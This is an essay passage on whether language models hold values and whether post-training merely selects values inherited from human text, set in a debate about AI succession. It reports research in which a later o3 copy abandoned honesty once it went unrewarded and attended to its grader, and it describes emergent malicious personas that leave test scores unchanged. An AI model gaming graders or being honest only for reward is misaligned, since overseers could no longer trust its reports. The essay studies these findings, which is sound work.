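These models are old now, and a Claude model may judge Claude leniently. Users expressed a much wider range of values than Claude did, and their most common value, authenticity, appeared in only 3.8% of conversations. Most of Claude's top values are about doing a job well for somebody else, as one would expect from a good employee. We could learn little from them about how a successor would live once there was nobody left to help, although rarer values in the data, such as child safety and filial piety, might be more informative.

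### Whether models have values at all

A sceptic can object that all these experiments measure behaviour, and that a language model that behaves honestly doesn't value honesty, just as a thermostat doesn't value warmth. Several of the researchers are careful on this point. Huang and colleagues, for example, say they judge values from patterns in the answers and make no claim about what the model is like inside.

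The evidence covers models' internal states as well as their behaviour. Researchers can turn the toxic persona feature and the persona vectors up or down, and the model's behaviour changes as expected. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) describes a direction in a model's activity that predicts which options it will prefer. The direction still predicted preferences, though less precisely, when the researchers told the model to play other characters with different tastes. It looks like something the model uses to evaluate options, and it is more general than anything in a thermostat.

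Caring about something for its own sake also requires the concern to persist when acting on it no longer brings a reward, which Højmark and colleagues tested. The later copy of o3 failed the test for honesty, so what looked like a value was largely a means to a score. A model that kept its promise whatever it believed about the grader would have a better claim to value honesty. None of these experiments shows whether any model has feelings about what it protects, and that would be a serious gap on Scheffler's account of valuing.

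The objection doesn't help the successionist. If models have no values, human values haven't passed to them, no matter how much human knowledge they hold. If models have values only in a weaker sense, the experiments on how training changes those values still apply.

### Whether later training only selects from what humans wrote

The better defence of inheritance is that pretraining gives a model a human-like range of values. On this view, post-training matters, but it only selects among those values, as an upbringing brings out some of a child's tendencies and discourages others.

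There is good evidence that models learn about human values while learning to predict human text. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that base models learn separate internal directions for five kinds of moral concern from predicting web text. Post-training selectively altered these directions but didn't create them. Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can also cause emergent misalignment, even though the grader supplies only a score and no examples of malicious behavior. They take this as a sign that a malicious persona was already present in the model.

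The evidence that selection explains everything is weaker. A model's internal direction for fairness may only help it recognise talk about fairness, which any good predictor of text has to do. It is also a stretch to say that o3's growing attention to its grader came from human writing. People do write about pleasing examiners, so the idea was available, but the simplest explanation is that the attention became a habit because training rewarded it.

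Even if the selection view is right, a kind model's kindness still comes from people, much as the daughter's love of music came from her father's letters. This is a form of inheritance, and a successionist can reasonably take some comfort in it. But the toxic persona came from the same library, and a model can move from one to the other without its exam scores changing. Whether a successor inherits the kindness then depends on which people, graders and earlier models do the selecting, and on whether they keep choosing kindness when something else scores better.
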